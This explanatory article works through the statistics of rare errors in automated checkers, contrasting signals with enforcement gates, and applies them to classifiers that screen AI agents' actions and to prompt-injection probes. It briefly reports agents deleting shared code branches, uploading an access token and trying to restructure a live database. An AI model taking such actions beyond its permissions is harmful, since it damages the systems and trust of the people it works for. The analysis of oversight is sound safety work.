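# How rare errors add up across automated decisions, and how reliable an enforcement component must be

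## Error rates, signals and hard limits

Automated checkers sort cases into safe and dangerous ones. A spam filter checks messages, a pressure switch checks a boiler, and a software classifier checks the commands a program is about to run. Every checker gets some cases wrong, often only one in a thousand or one in ten thousand. Whether that error rate is low enough depends on how many cases the checker handles, how many of them are dangerous, and what happens to its output next. Engineers of aircraft, reactors and chemical plants have worked on this problem for decades. AI developers took it up recently, when they began letting software act without a person approving each step.

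In network security, the same detector can be used to report a suspected attack or to block it. An intrusion detection system is software that watches a network or a computer for signs of an attack and reports them. *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (Radack, 2007) explains that an intrusion prevention system has the same capabilities and can also try to stop the attack. Administrators can usually switch prevention on or off for each type of alert. Suppose that one rule flags odd connections. With prevention off, an analyst finds the flag in a log the next morning and compares it with other records to decide whether it matters. With prevention on, the product cuts the connection or lets it pass before anyone reviews the decision. The rule has the same error rate in both settings, but a mistaken flag that would have taken a minute of the analyst's time can now stop a customer from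 logging in.

Both arrangements occur together in Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for writing software and running commands on a developer's computer. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step and carries it out. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a probe scans the web pages, files and command results that the agent is about to read. If a text looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the probe adds a warning and passes the text on, leaving the agent to decide how to respond. A separate classifier checks the agent's riskier actions before they run, and those it allows run without human approval. The same classifier also checks tasks that the agent hands to a helper agent. It can block the handover, but when the helper returns its results, the classifier only attaches a warning to them.

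Claude Code used to ask the user before it ran a command. Under the plan in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a classifier screens commands instead by default in new sessions on most individual and team subscriptions from August 14, 2026. An October 22 update extends this default to most Claude apps from the following week.

### Signal components and enforcement components

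A signal component is a part whose output informs a later decision. A smoke alarm makes a noise, and a person decides whether to open a window or call the fire brigade. A speedometer, in the words of a United Nations regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, "indicates to the driver the speed of his vehicle at any given moment". The reward in AI training is another example. It is a number that rates a model's answer, and the training procedure uses it to adjust the model.

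An enforcement component is a part whose output allows or blocks an action with no further check before the action takes effect. For example, heat opens a sprinkler valve and releases the water, and a speed limiter holds a lorry below a set speed whatever the driver does with the pedal. In the European rules for intelligent speed assistance in cars, warnings and speed control rely on the same detector. A draft with tracked changes from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) requires a function that informs the driver of the speed limit, plus either a warning function or a speed control function. The adopted regulation, in the consolidated text on EUR-Lex (2023), also calls for information on how long drivers leave the system on before switching it off, which matters because a speed control enforces the limit only while it is on.

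Chemical plants and refineries call the signal an alarm and the hard limit a trip. Fialkowski, Garcia and Sands cite the International Society of Automation's definition of an alarm as an audible or visible means of indicating to the operator a condition that requires a timely response. A trip is an emergency shutdown system that brings the plant to a safe state by itself. According to Foord's *Human factors result in alarms and trips failing to achieve the expected risk reduction*, designers typically assume that the alarm sounds first, so that the operator can save production, and that the trip acts if the operator does not.

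Because of this division of labour, reliability has to be measured across the whole alarm function, including the operator. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from Britain's safety regulator, HSE, counts the sensor, the annunciator and the operator's response as parts of one alarm function. Even a very good sensor is a poor safeguard if the operator is overworked. The operator's decision also can't be relied on to catch a case the alarm misses, because a silent alarm prompts nobody. A missed case therefore still does harm unless there is another safeguard, such as a trip.

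Computer scientists make the same distinction for programs that monitor other programs. The thesis *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes a verification monitor as giving a verdict on what a system has done without interfering, while an enforcer wraps around the system and suppresses a wrong action before it happens. It also describes an intermediate arrangement, adaptation, in which the monitor may let a violation occur and then repair the effects.

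### Hard limits and demands

Some violations cannot be repaired. A hard limit is a rule that must hold every time, because one breach does the harm. The pressure above which a vessel would burst is a hard limit, unlike the recommended tyre pressure of a car.

*Technical specifications*, a section of the online US Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), sets hard limits, called "safety limits", on reactor process variables to protect the barriers against an uncontrolled release of radioactivity. If a reactor exceeds one, the operating company must shut it down and may not restart it until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission agrees. If an automatic system protects such a variable, the company must set it to correct the problem before the reactor reaches the limit. The rules for fuel reprocessing plants are looser and allow either automatic or manual protective action, so an alarm and a person to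 respond can be enough.

A hard limit is a property of a rule, an enforcement component is part of a machine, and either can occur without the other. A spam filter that deletes messages unread is an enforcement component, though most of its mistakes do little harm. A rule against ever injecting a certain drug into the spine is a hard limit, even in a hospital that relies on its staff to remember it. Claude Code combines the two in what Anthropic calls "hard denies", a category of actions that the classifier should never approve. Sending code or secrets to an outside destination is one such action, and a user who wants it done must leave the mode or run the command by hand. The rule is absolute, but the classifier that applies it can make mistakes, and Anthropic says the mode as a whole "does not eliminate risk".

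A demand is an occasion when an enforcement component must act to prevent harm. For a sprinkler valve, only a fire counts as a demand. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic and programmable protective systems, builds on this idea. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?*, which explains the standard, lists anti-lock brakes and the protection systems of chemical plants as functions that wait for a demand. It contrasts them with functions that work all the time, such as burner control in a furnace, where a dangerous failure leads to a hazard unless another safeguard prevents it.

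### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

A checker's miss rate is the share of dangerous cases that it lets through. A smoke alarm that stays silent in one fire out of fifty has a miss rate of 2%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the checker flags or blocks, as when toast sets off a smoke alarm. Statisticians call these the false-negative rate and the false-positive rate, and Anthropic uses those names for its classifier, which allows or blocks actions.

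Lowering one error rate usually raises the other, just as a more sensitive smoke alarm detects more fires but also goes off more often for burnt toast. Anthropic split its classifier into two stages for this reason. A quick first stage is told to err on the side of blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders only what the first one flagged. The two errors also have different consequences. When the classifier blocks a harmless command, it sends the agent a reason, and the agent usually finds another way after one retry. When it allows a dangerous command, the command runs before the mistake can be corrected.

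The base rate is the share of all cases that are dangerous. It depends on the cases being checked, not on the checker. For example, the base rate for the same smoke alarm differs between a bedroom and a restaurant kitchen.

### The example service, and errors "per what"

The calculations from here on use an invented service. A company runs AI agents that take 1,000,000 actions a month on its customers' systems. One action in 1,000 is dangerous, meaning it would do harm if it ran, so there are 1,000 dangerous actions and 999,000 harmless ones each month. One checker reviews every action and alone decides whether it runs, so it is an enforcement component that faces 1,000 demands a month, or 12,000 a year. The figures are round to simplify the arithmetic and don't estimate any real product, but real agents do take actions of this kind. Anthropic's internal log of its agents' misbehaviour includes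 deleting branches of a shared code store after misreading an instruction, uploading an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and attempting to restructure a live database.

Suppose that the vendor of the checker promises one error in ten thousand. The promise has no content until the vendor adds the unit.

| One error in ten thousand, per … | Number of these in a year | Expected errors in a year |
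|---|---|---|
| decision | 12,000,000 | 1,200, misses and false alarms together |
| dangerous case | 12,000 | 1.2 misses |
| hour of operation | 8,760 | 0.9 |
| year of operation | 1 | 0.0001 |

The first line leaves out the most information. If all 1,200 errors were misses, the checker would let through a tenth of the dangerous actions and the promise would still be true. Even a checker that approved everything would be right in 99.9% of its decisions, because it would be wrong only about the 1,000 dangerous actions each month, but its miss rate would be 100%.

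Reliability engineers therefore insist that a failure rate state its denominator. Idaho National Laboratory's *Glossary* says of exposure time, the period in which a failure could occur, that "The units must be specified", and gives reactor-critical-years and system-operating-hours as examples. The laboratory's *Industry Average Parameter Estimates*, which contain the data US regulators use for their reactor risk models, list probabilities of failure on demand separately from failure rates. IEC 61508 also uses two measures, according to the testing company Intertek (2026). For a function that seldom has to act, the measure is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the function fails when it is needed. For one that acts often or continuously, it is the dangerous failure frequency, the average number of dangerous failures per hour. Converting between the lines of the table requires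 knowing the traffic and the base rate, and in a new service the base rate is often unknown.

### Random and systematic errors

Two checkers with the same miss rate can fail in different ways. A random error does not depend on the particular input, beyond whether that input is good or bad. A systematic error recurs whenever the same kind of input or condition recurs. For example, a smoke alarm with a loose contact errs at random if it misses one fire in fifty, whatever is burning. If an alarm's design does not respond to smouldering foam, it will miss every smouldering foam sofa, which is a systematic error.

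Engineers distinguish random hardware failures from systematic faults by their cause. The article on safety-related control systems in the International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia attributes random hardware failures to wear and tear, so they occur at unpredictable times. It attributes systematic faults to mistakes in specification and design, which stay hidden until a particular combination of inputs or an environmental condition exposes them. Software does not wear out, so its faults are systematic. Even on industrial plants, where hardware does wear out, Foord regards systematic errors and human factors as the dominant reason why alarms and trips fail. One of his cases is the Buncefield fuel depot in England, which had received a tank-level trip of a new design before the explosion there in 2005. The trip slipped into its test position unless someone locked it correctly, and nobody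 on the site had understood this. A trip with such a fault fails on every demand until someone discovers the problem, rather than on a small fraction of demands.

If the checker in the example service has a miss rate of 1%, ten dangerous actions get through in an average month. If the errors are random, the ten will be of mixed kinds, and an agent that repeats a dangerous action after a refusal has only a 1% chance of getting it past the checker the second time. If the errors are systematic, the ten may all be deletions wrapped in an unfamiliar script, and every further deletion of that kind will get through. The miss rate then depends on the month's mix of actions as much as on the checker, and it will rise if the agents start writing such scripts more often, even if nobody changes the checker.

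### Three questions and the evidence on them

The operator of such a service has to know how a miss rate per case translates into the chance of at least one miss in a month or a year. The operator also has to know how much the tolerable error rate differs between signal components and enforcement components. The usual claim is that a component that enforces a hard limit needs a much lower error rate. Somebody also has to choose the acceptable rate, which requires judging how bad the harm would be and what risks people already accept from aeroplanes and power stations.

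Probability theory determines exactly how rare errors add up across decisions, for given error rates and assumptions about independence, but it can't establish whether a real checker satisfies those assumptions. Engineering standards record the reliability that industries and their regulators have agreed to require, often as numerical targets. A certificate that a device meets a target is more a judgement about its design and upkeep than an observation of its failures.

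Engineers can use statistics to calculate how many trials without a failure are needed to support a given claim, provided that the trials resemble the cases to come. Some tests support weaker claims than people assume. Passing a check after maintenance shows that a standby system has no hidden fault at that moment, but Idaho National Laboratory warns that the check "provides absolutely no information about the probability of failure on a later demand".

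A controlled experiment can isolate a cause better than other methods because the researcher plants the errors and knows where they are, but the setting is artificial. When Anthropic compared its classifier with human reviewers, it had 1,053 paid testers work in an environment set up for the study and replaced one permission request in each session with a dangerous one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and none of their own work was at risk.

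Measurements of deployed systems avoid that problem, but they include few real dangerous actions. Such an action enters the data only if an agent attempts it in a real session and someone captures and labels it. Anthropic had 52 to set beside 10,000 ordinary actions, and added 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. Synthetic cases are plentiful, but the miss rate on them may not match the rate on real ones. Anthropic says that its result on a later set of artificial attacks is not the miss rate on real traffic. The figures also come from a vendor testing its own product. As Radack advised buyers of intrusion detection systems in 2007, it is still worth considering how far to trust data from other parties, which at the time often came with no explanation of how they were produced.

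Failure records include accidents that no tester thought of. An incident log lists the safeguard failures that somebody noticed and rarely lists the times the safeguard worked, so readers can learn from it how things go wrong, but not how often.

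## How small error rates add up over many decisions

A checker that errs once in ten thousand decisions gets any one decision right with probability 0.9999. Suppose that its errors are independent, meaning that an error in one decision makes an error in the next neither more nor less likely. The chance of two right decisions in a row is then 0.9999 × 0.9999, and the chance of n right decisions in a row is 0.9999 to the power n. Every other run contains at least one error. With p for the error rate per decision, the formula is:

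chance of at least one error in n decisions = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Decisions, at one error in 10,000 | Expected errors (np) | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63.2% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 95.0% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

When the expected number of errors, np, is small, it closely approximates the chance of at least one error. It counts a run with two errors twice, but this hardly matters while such runs are very rare. At 1,000 decisions, np gives 10%, and the exact chance is 9.5%. At 10,000 it gives 100%, which is too high, and at 30,000 it gives 300%, which is impossible for a probability. In all these cases, np is still the correct average number of errors.

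The 63% in the middle row is the approximate chance of at least one error whenever the number of decisions equals 1/p. Of many runs of 10,000 decisions, about 37% contain no error, another 37% contain exactly one, and the remaining 26% contain two or more, for an average of one error per run. The size of p makes little difference, because the chance of no errors in n decisions, (1 − 1/n)^n, approaches 1/e, or about 0.368, as n grows. Even with a die, where p is 1/6, six rolls produce at least one six 66.5% of the time.

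Error rates often differ from one decision to the next, and errors may depend on each other. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, give a formula that allows for both. Each step has a hazard, which is the chance that it fails if no earlier step has. Multiplying (1 − hazard) over all the steps gives the chance of a run without failure. They call the version with one constant rate "only a baseline", since dependence can make a flawless run much more or much less likely than that version implies.

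### Working back from a target

If a run must stay free of errors with probability s, solving (1 − p)^n = s gives its maximum length, n = ln(s) / ln(1 − p). *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives this result for language models that work through long tasks. The derivation assumes that a model has constant accuracy per step and never corrects a mistake, though the paper's own experiments contradict the assumption of constant accuracy.

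| Error rate per decision | Longest run with a 50% chance of no error | With a 90% chance | With a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 68 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 692 | 105 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,931 | 1,053 | 100 |

Each tenfold cut in the error rate makes the run about ten times longer. Sinha and colleagues argue on this basis that benchmarks of short tasks can make progress in AI look slower than it is. Raising accuracy by less than one percentage point, from 99% to 99.9%, lengthens the run that has even odds of being error-free from 68 steps to 692. The table also shows that requiring 99% confidence instead of even odds makes the run about seventy times shorter. At that confidence, a component that errs once in ten thousand decisions can make only a hundred of them.

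The formula also gives the highest error rate the user can allow. If the user will accept a total chance of failure α, p must be no higher than 1 − (1 − α)^(1/n), which is close to α/n when α is small. For a 1% chance of any error over a million decisions, the rate has to be about 1 in 100 million. A rate of 1 in 10,000 is 10,000 times too high, and even a rate of 1 in a million would give a 63% chance of at least one error.

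Auditors can use the same arithmetic to calculate how many cases they must examine for a good chance of seeing a rare failure. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) applies it to failures in which two stages of an AI system go wrong on the same case.

### One ruined result or many separate harms

The chance of at least one error matters most in a chain, where one error ruins the whole result. In Sinha and colleagues' test task, a model looks up one number after another and keeps a running total. Once one wrong addition has spoiled the total, a second does the user no further harm, so the user cares whether there was any error and hardly at all about how many.

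With invoice approval, by contrast, a mistaken payment costs only its own amount and doesn't affect the other payments. The harm therefore depends on how many errors there are, and the expected number, np, grows in proportion to the number of decisions without levelling off.

The same reduction in error rate affects chained decisions and separate ones differently. At one error in 10,000, a run of 100,000 decisions has a 99.995% chance of containing at least one error, and contains ten on average. If the error rate falls to one in 100,000, a chain of that length succeeds 37% of the time, up from 0.005%. If the decisions are separate invoices, the expected number of wrong payments falls from ten to one. At least one wrong payment is still more likely than not, but the company avoids 90% of the expected loss. Accuracy therefore still matters for separate harms, even when some error is almost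 certain. Doubling the number of invoices at the original error rate barely changes the chance of at least one wrong payment, which is already close to 100%, but it doubles the expected number of wrong payments.

Some chains of decisions still succeed after an error because the agent corrects it. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports recovery from a first mistake in about 76% of software engineering cases but only 16% to 18% of computer-use cases. Correcting an error within the chain does not undo actions that have already taken effect outside it, such as sending a payment or an email.

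As with the invoices, the number of dangerous actions that an enforcement component lets through usually matters, because each one does its own harm. The exception is a breach that ends the operation, such as an explosion that destroys a plant. Such a breach can happen only once, so the chance of at least one breach is the better measure.

### Expected breaches of a hard limit

A breach happens when an agent attempts a dangerous action and the enforcement component misses it. Multiplying the number of actions by the base rate gives the number of dangerous ones, and multiplying that by the miss rate gives the number that get through:

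expected breaches = actions × base rate × miss rate

In the example service, a checker that catches 90% of dangerous actions has a miss rate of 10%. This gives 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 100 expected breaches a month, or more than three a day.

Suppose the company will accept one expected breach in ten years. The service faces 120,000 demands in that time, so the checker may miss only one of them on average, a miss rate of about 8.3 in a million. The table also shows the chance of at least one breach, assuming independent errors.

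| Miss rate | Expected breaches | At least one in a month | At least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 a month | practically certain | practically certain |
| 1% | 10 a month | over 99.99% | practically certain |
| 0.1% | 1 a month | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 0.01% | 1.2 a year | 9.5% | 70% |
| 0.00083% (8.3 in a million) | 1 in ten years | 0.8% | 9.5% |

Reducing the miss rate from 10% to 8.3 in a million means cutting misses by a factor of 12,000. A checker that misses one dangerous action in ten thousand would still miss twelve times too many. Even at 8.3 in a million, which gives one expected breach in ten years, the chance of at least one breach in that period is again 63%. A company that wanted to be 99% sure of ten years without a breach would need a miss rate of about 1 in 12 million.

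The formula leaves out false alarms. A checker that blocked every action would allow no breaches, but it would also stop the service from doing any work. Any required miss rate must therefore be paired with a limit on false alarms.

The three factors on the right-hand side have equal weight, so making dangerous actions ten times rarer reduces breaches as much as cutting the checker's miss rate to a tenth. The company can make them rarer by, for example, training the agents better or removing permissions they do not need. If only one action in a million were dangerous, the service would face one demand a month. A miss rate of 1 in 120, or 0.83%, would then keep expected breaches to one in ten years. An ordinary checker may well reach that rate, whereas 8.3 in a million is far harder to reach and even harder to demonstrate.

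Making dangerous actions rarer reduces breaches proportionally only if the checker's miss rate stays the same, and it may not. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 dangerous actions a month are crude and 100 are subtle, and that the checker misses 0.1% of the crude ones and 10% of the subtle ones. The expected number of breaches is 0.9 + 10 = 10.9 a month. If better training removes all the crude actions and none of the subtle ones, the base rate falls by 90%, but the expected number of breaches falls only to 10, because the overall miss rate rises from about 1.1% to 10%. To get the full benefit, the company has to reduce the kinds of action that the checker misses most often.

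A gate can also change how much an agent does. *NOMOS* (2026) tested gates that enforce written company policies on the calls an AI agent makes to other software. In retail tasks, violations fell from 188 without the gate to 40 with it, over 456 simulations in each condition. The gated agent made almost as many changes to the data, 1.28 per simulation compared with 1.34, so the fall did not come from doing less. If the agent had attempted the same violations both times, the gate's miss rate would have been about 21%. This estimate is rough because an agent that meets a refusal may try something else. In airline tasks, the gated agent made far fewer changes, 0.46 per simulation compared with 1.65, so comparing violation counts there would mix the effect of the gate's decisions with that of less activity.

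### Independent errors and shared errors

The chance of at least one error depends heavily on whether the errors are independent, but the expected number of errors does not, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages even when the parts depend on one another.

Take 1,000 decisions with an error rate of 0.001 each. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 63%, and there will seldom be more than three. At the other extreme, all the decisions share one cause of failure. For example, every decision may rely on the same list of forbidden commands, and there may be a 0.1% chance that the list fails to load that day. On 999 days out of 1,000 nothing goes wrong, and on the remaining day all 1,000 decisions do. The expected number of errors is one in both cases. Many real cases lie in between, as when decisions fail in batches:

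| Decisions that fail together | Chance of at least one error | Errors each time a batch fails | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent errors) | 63.2% | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 9.5% | 10 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 100 | 1 |
| 1,000 (one shared cause) | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 |

Whether shared errors are better or worse than independent ones depends on the harm. A chain of 1,000 steps succeeds 99.9% of the time if its errors are fully shared, and 37% of the time if they are independent. If the harms are separate and add up, the average loss is the same either way. But a company that can restore one deleted database a day may not be able to restore a thousand at once, in which case it would prefer errors to be spread out. Shared errors do the most damage when a second component is supposed to catch what the first one missed. Li proves that the same kind of dependence that helps a chain hurts a redundant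 system.

The chance of at least one error can also be higher than it would be if errors were independent. Suppose a checker restarts once in every batch of 1,000 decisions, at a random point, and wrongly approves the one request that arrives during the restart. Each decision still has an error rate of 0.001 and the expected number of errors is still one, but the chance of at least one error is 100% because every batch contains exactly one. An operator who knows only the individual error rates can therefore say only that the chance of at least one error in 1,000 decisions is between 0.1% and 100%.

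The measured dependence between errors varies from task to task. Li tested AI systems that first classify network traffic and then identify the variant of an attack. Across six language models and two datasets, the correlation between errors at the two stages averaged 0.30, but it was close to zero on one of the datasets. The correlation arose because samples that were hard at one stage tended to be hard at the other, not from using the same model for both stages.

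Li shows by a small example that, with three or more decisions, knowing how often each pair of errors coincides is not enough to calculate the total risk. In the example, three decisions each fail half the time, and each pair fails together 27% of the time. These rates fit a system in which no decision fails in 27% of runs, exactly two fail in 69% and all three fail in 4%. They also fit a system in which none fail in 4% of runs, exactly one fails in 69% and all three fail in 27%. The chance of at least one failure is 73% in the first system and 96% in the second, compared with 87.5% if the errors were independent.

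### The union bound

An engineer who does not know how errors depend on each other can still set an upper limit on the risk. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, a rule called the union bound, or Boole's inequality. If a pump fails on 3% of days and a valve on 2%, at least one of them fails on no more than 5% of days. If they fail together on 1% of days, the true figure is 4%, because the sum counts those days twice. The bound holds however the failures are related, because the sum counts every day with a failure at least once.

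When all decisions have the same error rate, the bound is np, the shortcut from the beginning of this section. The product np is a good estimate only when errors are rare and roughly independent, but it is always a valid upper limit. At a miss rate of 8.3 in a million, the example service therefore has at most a 10% chance of at least one breach in a year, even if the misses come in clusters.

The guarantee holds only while the miss rate stays at that level. If errors are systematic, the miss rate can rise when the agents' mix of actions changes.

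How far the bound overstates the true risk depends on how often failures coincide. For a planner that must avoid collisions, *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) shows that the bound is exact if no two failures ever happen together and loosest if they all always do. Between these extremes, a collision at one moment does not usually imply a collision at another, and the overstatement then shrinks with the square of the total risk. With independent errors, a bound of 10% corresponds to a true risk of about 9.5%, and a bound of 1% to 0.995%. Users of such planners mostly set limits below 1%, so they lose very little by ignoring dependence.

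### Dividing a risk budget

The union bound lets an engineer start from a total acceptable risk, called a risk budget, and divide it among the steps or components. If the shares add up to no more than the budget, the chance of at least one failure stays within it. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026), on the control of systems under random disturbances, uses the term risk allocation for the list of shares.

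The simplest allocation gives every step the same share. With a budget of 10% and three steps, each step may fail 3.3% of the time. If each step kept to that limit even after all the earlier ones had succeeded, the total under the product formula would be 9.7%, only slightly below the union bound's 10%. In Li's security systems, however, a stage with a stricter limit leaves more possible answers open and passes more cases to a human analyst. Li tried to free up some of the budget by measuring how often the two stages failed together. When the auditor could see both stages at once, the limit on total risk was 13.7% tighter than the union bound. Combining separate certificates for the stages tightened it by only 0.6% on average.

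Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a way to monitor AI systems in operation that divides the allowed probability of failure evenly. They attribute a system's risk to its datasets, hardware and models, and cap the expected harm from each. They allow a total probability δ that any of the three exceeds its cap at any of the next T steps. There are 3T possible failures, so each is allowed a probability of δ/(3T). If δ is 1% and T is 1,000, that is 3.3 in a million. The result does not require the three sources of risk to be independent, which matters because a flaw in a dataset can easily become a flaw in the model trained on it.

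This approach requires the monitor to estimate very small probabilities correctly. The monitor never observes the risks directly, so its estimate for each occasion must be far enough below the share to cover its calibration error. In the example, that error must be smaller than 3.3 in a million. Banerjee and Raju say that calibration has to be established for each deployment and that an even split "need not be efficient". *CENTRY* shows how to divide a budget, but the harder task of determining whether a component keeps to its share remains.

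Splitting an error budget unevenly often makes better use of it. Suppose the company behind the example service replaces its single checker with two gates, one for commands with 11,000 demands a year and one for payments with 1,000. It accepts a 1% chance of any breach in a year. If each gate gets half of that, the command gate may miss 1 demand in 2.2 million and the payment gate 1 in 200,000. Payments may be easier to check, since a fixed spending cap can stop many bad ones, so the company could give the payment gate only a tenth of the budget. The payment gate's limit would then tighten to 1 miss in 1 million demands, while the command gate's would relax to 1 in 1.2 million. Finding the best split takes extra work. *Chance-Constrained Nonlinear Covariance Control via Robust Linearization Remainder Bounds* (2026) keeps an even split for one of its budgets because optimising the shares would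 add a variable for every step.

An even split is impossible when there is no last step, because any fixed share, however small, eventually uses up the budget. The shares can shrink instead. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) does this for an AI agent that keeps proposing changes to itself, each of which has to pass statistical tests. The share for the j-th audit is proportional to 1/j², so the sum is finite however many audits follow. With a total budget of 1%, the first audit gets about 0.6%, the tenth 0.006% and the hundredth 0.00006%. A risk of error at every attempt therefore does not make an eventual error certain, as *SGM* (2025) points out for self-modifying systems. The paper adds that controlling the total error does not ensure that gathering enough evidence is practical, and a smaller share generally requires more evidence before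 a change can pass.

A gate with a constant miss rate cannot follow such a schedule. Its ten-thousandth demand is as risky as its first, so if errors are independent, the chance of at least one breach approaches 100% as demands continue. The operator therefore has to state the budget for a fixed period, such as a year or the planned life of the service.

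## Why a hard limit needs a lower error rate than a signal

Suppose the company behind the example service buys a detector with a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. Each month it flags 900 of the 1,000 dangerous actions and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its 10,890 flags are correct. Whether the detector is good enough depends on what the company does with the flags.

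### One detector, two uses

The company may only want to know how often its agents attempt something dangerous. The share of actions flagged, 1.089%, is almost eleven times the true base rate of 0.1%, but the company can correct it, because it knows where the flags come from:

share flagged = base rate × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate

Solving for the base rate gives:

base rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate)

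For the example service this is (0.01089 − 0.01) / 0.89 = 0.001, which is the true figure. Epidemiologists use the same correction, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, when they measure a disease with an imperfect test. It dates from *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which showed that the raw share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common the disease is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI judges, language models that grade the output of other models.

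The denominator of the formula is Youden's J, which is 1 minus the miss rate minus the false-alarm rate. J is 1 for a perfect checker and 0.89 for this one. It is 0 for a checker that flags dangerous and harmless actions equally often. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues point out in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that the share of actions flagged is then the same whatever the base rate, so nobody can calculate the base rate from it.

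Now suppose the company lets the detector block whatever it flags. Each month, the detector blocks 9,990 harmless actions and lets 100 dangerous ones run. The correction doesn't help here, because the company can use it to estimate how many dangerous actions got through but not to identify them, and by then they have done their harm.

A high J doesn't make a detector a good gate either. A detector with the two error rates swapped, missing 1% and raising false alarms on 10%, also has a J of 0.89. It would let through only 10 dangerous actions but block 99,900 harmless ones. J gives the two error rates equal weight, but the company has 999 harmless actions for every dangerous one, and the two kinds of mistake do different amounts of harm.

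### Why errors average out in one use only

Random errors cause the detector to flag a few more actions than expected in one month and a few fewer in the next. The more actions the company counts, the smaller these fluctuations are relative to the total. Edwards and colleagues give a formula for the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth. The table shows the standard error for the example service, assuming the detector's error rates are known.

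| Period | Dangerous actions attempted | Standard error of the estimate | Breaches if the detector is the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 33 | 21 (64%) | 3 |
| Month | 1,000 | 117 (12%) | 100 |
| Year | 12,000 | 404 (3%) | 1,200 |

Over a longer period, the estimate's relative error shrinks, but breaches of a hard limit accumulate. Blocking a harmless action on Monday does not make up for failing to block the deletion of a database on Tuesday.

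When the purpose is to measure a rate, errors in opposite directions also offset each other. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used an AI judge to check whether recommended items were in a catalogue. Against human labels, the judge made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other, so its reported rate was off by only four percentage points. Those figures imply that it was wrong on about 12% of items. The paper notes that the small net error does not show how reliable the judge is on a single item, which is the figure that matters for a gate.

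This tolerance for errors depends on knowing the error rates. If the detector's real false-alarm rate were 1.1% while the company believed it was 1%, the formula would put the base rate at 0.21%, more than double the true value. If the real false-alarm rate were 0.9%, the estimate would be negative. More traffic would not help, because the same mistake affects every month's figure. To estimate the false-alarm rate with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points, the company would have to label about a million harmless actions.

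Corrected estimates can be unreliable when an error rate comes from too few labels. Edwards and colleagues correct an HIV survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants tested positive. The correction lowers the estimate from 5.3% to 2.4%, but the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, mostly because the false-alarm rate came from only 32 people without HIV. In the catalogue study, three of the four corrected figures for one catalogue fell below zero because one of the error rates came from too few labels.

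Error rates can also change with the material being judged. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured how well AI judges graded two models' answers to the same biology questions. One judge had a J of 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. A mismatch in the error rates distorts the result in proportion to 1/J, so the distortion is larger when the judge is weak. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models produced a confident ranking in the wrong order.

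A change in the base rate is easier to measure than its level. If the base rate in the example service doubles, the share flagged rises by 0.089 percentage points, and dividing by J gives the true increase of 0.1 points. The false-alarm rate cancels in the subtraction if it has stayed the same. A mediocre detector can therefore show whether the agents are getting worse, even if it is far from reliable enough to be trusted to stop them.

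In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a language model sorted 65,704 pairs drawn from different reviewers into similar and not similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, it had missed 12.9% of the similar ones and wrongly matched 3.2% of the others. The researchers corrected for both error rates, assuming the rates held across the whole set. They needed only the overall share of similar pairs, so they could tolerate thousands of wrong verdicts on individual pairs. AI training also combines many imperfect rewards, though experiments with faulty rewards show that it can tolerate only a limited amount of error.

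### The cost of blocking

An enforcement component can fail by missing a dangerous action or by blocking a harmless one. The harm from needless blocks limits how strict the component can be, and the company can weigh that harm against the harm from a miss for each action.

Let p be the probability that a particular action is dangerous, given everything the checker knows about it. Blocking the action costs something only if it was harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × false-alarm cost. Allowing it costs something only if it was dangerous, so the expected cost is p × miss cost. Blocking is cheaper when p is above this threshold:

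blocking threshold = false-alarm cost / (false-alarm cost + miss cost)

If a needless block and a breach cost the same, the gate should block an action when the chance of a breach is above 50%. If a needless block costs $1 and a breach costs $1,000, that threshold falls to about 0.1%, so the gate should block some actions that are almost certainly harmless. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that checks card payments. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 for annoying the customer, plus the 2% of the payment it would have earned. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the full amount, plus the $20 that catching the fraudster would have been worth. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment only if the chance of fraud is above 40%, but it should refuse a $1,000 payment if the chance is above 3.8%.

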